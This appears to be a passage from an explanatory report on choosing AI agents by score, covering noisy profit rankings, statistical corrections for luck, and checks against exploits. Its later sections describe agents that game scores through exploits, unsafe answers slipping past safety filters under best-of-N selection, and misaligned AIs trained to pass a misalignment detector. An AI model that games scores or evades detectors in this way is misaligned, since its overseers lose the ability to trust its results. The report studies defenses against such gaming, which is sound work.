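The same effect could influence which agent a person chooses. If a platform displays only its three most profitable agents, users may choose one of them even if they don't prefer high profits or high risk. The platform's decision to rank by profit would then largely determine which agents people use.

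### Whether people pick the riskier agents

These studies show that profit rankings are noisy and that agents differ in how much risk they take. None of them records which agents people picked from a ranking, so they don't show whether users choose the riskier ones.

Some evidence suggests that people put money behind AI traders. Datawallet published instructions for copying the Alpha Arena models, whose trades on the exchange were public. A user could enter a model's account address into a separate service, which would then repeat its trades automatically. The page does not include a count of users who did this. Ross describes an online betting market on which model would win or lose the most, but betting that a model will win is not the same as trusting it with savings.

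The 3,505 funded accounts are the largest example. Their owners chose settings for their own agents instead of picking one from a list of past results, so the accounts show that people will fund AI traders but not how they choose between them. It is also unknown whether users who had seen others succeed chose riskier settings.

On human copy-trading platforms, a few highly ranked traders attract most of the copiers, so users would plausibly follow the most profitable AI agents too. But people may treat agents differently, for example by trusting a familiar company's model regardless of its rank.

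Researchers could search the exchange's public data for accounts that copied an Alpha Arena model's trades, then check whether money moved toward models with higher leverage after controlling for returns. DX Research Group, which stores every change users make to their agents' settings, could show a profit ranking to a random half of its users and compare how much risk the two halves chose afterwards.

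## Selection rules meant to correct for luck and cheating

Statisticians, economists and AI researchers have proposed alternatives to simply keeping the agent with the highest score. Most of these rules correct for luck, but a rule that does this well may do nothing about exploits or may even favor them.

### Retesting the finalists

The simplest remedy for luck is to retest the leading candidates on fresh tasks and ignore their first scores. In the earlier example of 90 steady agents (true quality 1, noise 1) and 10 risky ones (true quality 0, noise 3), the top scorer after one test each is a risky agent 73% of the time.

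If the developer retests the top ten agents nine times each and picks the one with the best new average, that chance falls to about 15%. This takes 190 tests, including the first test of all 100 agents. Testing all 100 agents nine times each would take 900 tests and leave the chance at 30%, because all ten risky agents would still be candidates, whereas usually only about two of them reach the top ten after the first test.

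The table compares retesting with a rule that subtracts a multiple of each agent's noise from its score. This rule assumes the developer already knows how noisy each agent is.

| Rule | Total tests | Chance that a risky agent wins | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100 | 73% | 0.27 |
| Highest score minus 1 × noise | 100 | 30% | 0.70 |
| Highest score minus 2 × noise | 100 | 7% | 0.93 |
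| Retest top ten, 9 times each | 190 | 15% | 0.85 |
| Retest top ten, 25 times each | 350 | 4% | 0.96 |
| Random pick | 0 | 10% | 0.90 |

A random pick does well here only because 90% of the agents are equally good.

### Shrinking scores toward the average

A developer who can't afford more tests can discount each score according to its noise. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe a version of the correction that Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse:

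adjusted score = average + w × (score − average)

w = Q² / (Q² + N²)

Here the average is taken over all candidates' scores, Q is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates, and N is the standard deviation of the noise in this candidate's score. A noisier score has a smaller w, which brings the adjusted score closer to the average.

Suppose the average is 50 and Q is 5. A steady agent scores 60 with noise of 2, and a risky agent scores 68 with noise of 10. The steady agent's w is 25/29, or 0.86, so its adjusted score is 58.6. The risky agent's w is 25/125, or 0.2, so its adjusted score is 53.6. The steady agent is now ahead, and the risky one would need a score of about 93 to beat it.

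The developer has to estimate both Q and N, usually from repeated tests. Berman and colleagues point out that the estimate of Q is rough when there are few candidates, and that shrinkage can undervalue a candidate that really is far better than the rest.

### Penalizing uncertain estimates

The rule in the table subtracts a multiple of the noise from each estimate, but the size of that multiple still has to be chosen. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, calculate it from the data so that, at a confidence level chosen in advance, the selected option's true benefit is at least as high as its penalized estimate.

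They apply the rule to American social programs, using estimates of the benefit from each dollar of net government spending. Among eight programs for people over 25, an employment service had the highest estimate, $1.39, but its standard error was $1.11. Health insurance for single adults had an estimate of $1.16 with a standard error of $0.04. Choosing by the highest estimate alone would put the whole budget into the employment service, while the penalized rule gives large shares to health insurance and to housing vouchers in Chicago. The vouchers' estimated benefit was $0.65, so a strong preference for precision can direct money to programs with much lower estimated benefits.

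This kind of penalty also counts against candidates with few tests, so a promising new agent may lose to a mediocre one with a long record. The pessimistic best-of-n rule that Yu and colleagues tested has a similar drawback, since it penalizes unfamiliar answers.

### When fixed penalties fail

*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2026) proves that picking the highest estimate can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible rule. The same is true of subtracting a fixed multiple of the noise from each estimate before picking the highest, whatever the multiple.

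In an example based on their proof, each of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The developer can measure 72 of them exactly, but its estimates for the other 28 are extremely noisy. The highest estimate almost always belongs to one of the 28, so picking it yields about 1 on average. Picking the best of the 72 yields about 51 on average.

Subtracting a multiple of the noise from each score would help in this example, but it fails when noise levels are more mixed. The luckiest of 28 very noisy candidates will typically be overestimated by about two standard deviations, so the developer has to subtract more than twice the noise to rule it out. The same rule lowers the score of a candidate with a true quality of 10 and noise of 3 by more than 6 points. That candidate may then lose to one whose quality is known to be exactly 5.

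The rule they recommend instead ignores the noisiest candidates. It draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the candidates, starting with the least noisy, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The cutoff is random because a developer who doesn't know how widely true quality varies can't tell how much noise is too much. In the example with 100 candidates, this rule earns about 21 on average.

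Their 2023 preprint of the same title gives the guarantee that if a fraction c of the candidates have sufficiently small noise, the rule earns on average at least c²/20 of what someone who knew every true value would earn. With 100 candidates and c equal to one half, "sufficiently small" means at most about a fifteenth of the expected best true value among 50 candidates. The guarantee also requires true values that are never negative and all come from the same distribution, and noise that follows a bell curve.

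The guarantee is weak in practice. In the example, the guaranteed value is only about 1.6, far less than the 21 that the rule achieves. The guarantee is still useful because it doesn't shrink as the number of candidates grows. A developer who knows the distribution of true quality can do better by choosing the candidate with the highest expected quality given its score. Shrinkage calculates this expected quality when both quality and noise follow bell curves.

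### When correcting the winner's score changes the decision

If all scores are equally noisy, shrinkage moves every score toward the average by the same proportion. The developer gets a more realistic forecast but still picks the same agent.

Berman and colleagues therefore separate two goals: estimating the winner's true quality and minimizing regret, which is the quality lost by not choosing the best candidate. A method that serves the first goal can harm the second. For example, choosing the winner with half of the tests and measuring its quality with the other half gives an unbiased estimate, but leaves less data for the choice.

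Suppose a developer has 50 tests of each of two agents, whose true qualities differ by half the standard deviation of a single test. If the developer uses all the tests to choose, they pick the worse agent 0.6% of the time. Using only half of them raises this to 3.9%. Retesting finalists avoids this increase only if the retests are added to the tests that would otherwise have decided the choice.

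A correction can improve the decision when the developer must compare the winner with something else. Suppose switching agents is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 2 points. If a new agent leads the current one by 3 points but the corrected lead is 1 point, the developer should keep the current agent. However, corrections usually make estimates more variable, and Berman and colleagues warn that a manager may then be unable to tell whether the new option is better.

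In their simulations, the best correction depended on how different the options were. When the options were equally or almost equally good, the least biased estimates came from splitting the data in half, choosing an option on each half, measuring it on the other half, and averaging the two results. When the options differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected score was best. To minimize regret, the researchers recommend picking the option with the highest average whenever the options differ at all. But the options in these simulations had roughly equal noise, so the results aren't evidence against using shrinkage to choose between a steady agent and a risky one.

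### Prizes by lottery

These corrections assume that candidates don't react to the ranking, but people in a contest do, and a single prize gives them a reason to take risks. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He said he modeled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

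In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first forecaster thinks is 20% likely. If the first forecaster instead claims a probability above 90%, they would expect to win 80% of the time.

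They prove that no rule without an element of chance can always make honesty the strictly best choice. Their own rule awards the prize by lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The scores run from 0 to 1 and come from a formula that gives honest probabilities the highest expected score, such as 1 minus the squared error. In the example, the first forecaster would expect to win 50.5% of the time by honestly saying 80%, but 49.4% by saying 95%. Exaggeration lowers the chance of winning because it lowers the expected score, and the chance of winning now depends on the score instead of on who comes first.

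The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. In a field of n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues also propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, and forecasters believe that they are, forecasters still do best by reporting their true beliefs, and the best forecaster becomes nearly certain to win as the number of events grows.

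The lottery may need a very large number of events. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Frongillo and colleagues that, with n entrants, the number of events needed grows like n log n, compared with log n for the usual rule when everyone is honest. Ignoring constants, a contest with 100 entrants would need about 100 times as many events under the lottery. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used the lottery.

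One proposed method scores forecasters against a weighted combination of the other forecasters' predictions instead of against what happened. A forecaster who said 6% when the true probability was 5% then loses little if the unlikely event occurs. On real forecasting data, its scores predicted forecasters' performance on new questions better than the usual scores did. The method uses no lottery, but the researchers could not directly analyze whether it makes honesty the best strategy.

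A lottery works by removing an incentive. So when a developer is choosing among 100 fixed agents that don't respond to the ranking, a lottery only makes the choice less accurate.

### Risk-adjusted scores

The Sharpe ratio, which divides a fund's extra return by its variability, penalizes erratic results. But variability includes large gains as well as large losses, so a manager can raise the ratio by giving away part of an unusually large gain.

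Suppose the safe investment earns nothing, and a fund gains 5% in each of nine years and 50% in the tenth. Its average return is 9.5%, its standard deviation is 13.5 points and its Sharpe ratio is 0.7. If the manager had thrown away most of the last year's profit and reported only 10%, the average would be 5.5%, the standard deviation 1.5 points and the Sharpe ratio 3.7. A manager can get a similar effect without throwing money away by selling the right to unusually large gains in return for a steady fee.

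William Goetzmann and colleagues published a "manipulation-proof" measure in 2007 to prevent this. When the safe investment earns nothing, it is

1/(1 − ρ) × ln(average of (1 + r)^(1 − ρ))

where r is the return in each period and ρ, which must differ from 1, is the investor's dislike of risk. Lowering any period's return always lowers this measure. With ρ set to 3, the fund in the example scores 7.5% with its full profit and 5.3% without it.

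However, no formula can detect a risk that has not yet appeared in the returns, so the insurance-selling fund that Foster and Young described looks excellent by either measure until it crashes.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for the number of strategies someone has tried. It compares the best strategy's Sharpe ratio with the highest ratio expected from luck alone among that many strategies. It also adjusts for the length of the record and for returns that don't follow a bell curve.

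Suppose a developer tests 100 independent trading agents on five years of past prices, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.3. If an agent has no skill, its measured ratio over five years has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a single agent without skill would have only about a 0.2% chance of reaching 1.3. But the best of 100 such agents would have a ratio of about 1.1 on average. The winner is only 0.4 standard deviations above that, which is weak evidence of skill.

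Correcting for luck requires a complete count of everything the developer tried, including the agents they discarded. A developer who runs 100 trials but reports five will still make the winner look skilled.

### Checking conduct separately

None of these rules is enough to deal with exploits. Suppose a third agent in the shrinkage example uses an exploit that gives it a score of 70 on every test, with noise of only 1. Its adjusted score is 69.2, well above the scores of both honest agents. Retesting would confirm its lead, and a penalty for noise would barely lower its score.

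Detecting an exploit takes information that isn't in the score, such as the agent's code or a record of its actions. A developer can use this information to check each candidate and reject any that fails, whatever its score, as the Vesper search system does. This is safer than deducting points, because a candidate can still win if its exploit gains more points than the deduction removes.

Strict selection can undo much of the benefit of checking for exploits, as with the inspections discussed earlier. Suppose 10% of candidates use an exploit, and a check catches 90% of them while passing all honest candidates. A candidate picked at random from those that passed then has only a 1.1% chance of having used an exploit. But if exploits always outscore honest work, the top scorer among 100 that passed has a 67% chance of having used one.

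Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied this effect in answers that break safety rules. In a simulation, about 2% of the answers that passed the check were unsafe, and their scores were much noisier than the safe answers' scores. Picking the highest-scoring answer raised the share of unsafe winners from 2% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. The average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

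Another test used real language models and 714 harmful requests. One model wrote 256 answers to each request, a second model filtered out answers it judged unsafe, and a reward model ranked the rest. A separate classifier then judged whether the top-ranked answer was unsafe. When the number of answers per request increased from one to 256, the share of unsafe top-ranked answers rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model but fell to 6.8% with another, although the answers and the filter were the same.

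The difference came from how the two reward models ranked unsafe answers that had passed the filter. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by improving the ranking as well as the filter. The effect was much smaller than in the simulation. The classifier that judged safety makes mistakes too, so these percentages are approximate.

A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it independently caught 90% of the exploits that the first missed, the 67% risk with 100 candidates would fall to about 10%.

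A check's value also depends on whether developers use it to filter finished candidates or to train them. The blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical case in which 90% of training methods produce a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers didn't intend. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If developers discard every AI that fails and try another method, an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train an AI to pass, and misaligned AIs can easily learn to do so, the chance probably stays near 10%.

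Filtering also has limits. If only 1% of methods worked and aligned AIs were twice as likely to pass, an AI that passed would have a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that the methods may tend to succeed or fail together, so trying another one may not help. The 50% figure is for the first AI that passes. It could be lower if developers collect many that passed and pick the highest scorer, for the same reason as in the calculation about exploits.

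### Choosing at random from the top

A developer can limit this effect by not always picking the highest-scoring choice. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced one such rule, called quantilization, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The developer ranks the possible choices by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 10% when q is 0.1.

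The rule, which picks at random from the top fraction q of candidates, limits expected harm to 1/q times the harm from picking at random from all of them. If q is 10%, each candidate in the top 10% is ten times as likely to be chosen as under a fully random pick, and the others are never chosen, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large.

In the example where exploits made up 1.1% of the candidates that passed a check, quantilization with q = 0.1 keeps the risk of choosing an exploit at or below 11%. This limit holds for any number of candidates, whereas picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would almost certainly select an exploit.

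If scores follow a bell curve, a random pick from the top 10% averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, lower than the 2.5 for the best of 100. Picking from the top 1% instead (q = 0.01) raises the average to about 2.7, but allows up to 100 times the harm of a random pick from all the agents.

The limit is useful only if a random pick is fairly safe. If one candidate in ten uses an exploit and exploits get the highest scores, every candidate in the top 10% uses one, so quantilization that picks from the top 10% will always choose an exploit. The LessWrong essay *when to use quantilization* discusses a system that learns from a human teacher and a reward function the teacher wrote. The essay assumes that the teacher may forget to rule out some failures, but not the ones they often make themselves.

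Quantilization also isn't always the best choice, even when the random pick is safe. The University of Cambridge's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019), a notice for a talk on a paper by Ryan Carey, says quantilization gives the best guarantee when the examples a system learns from are good enough and the proxy score overstates performance. If the proxy understates performance, either copying the examples or maximizing the score is better.
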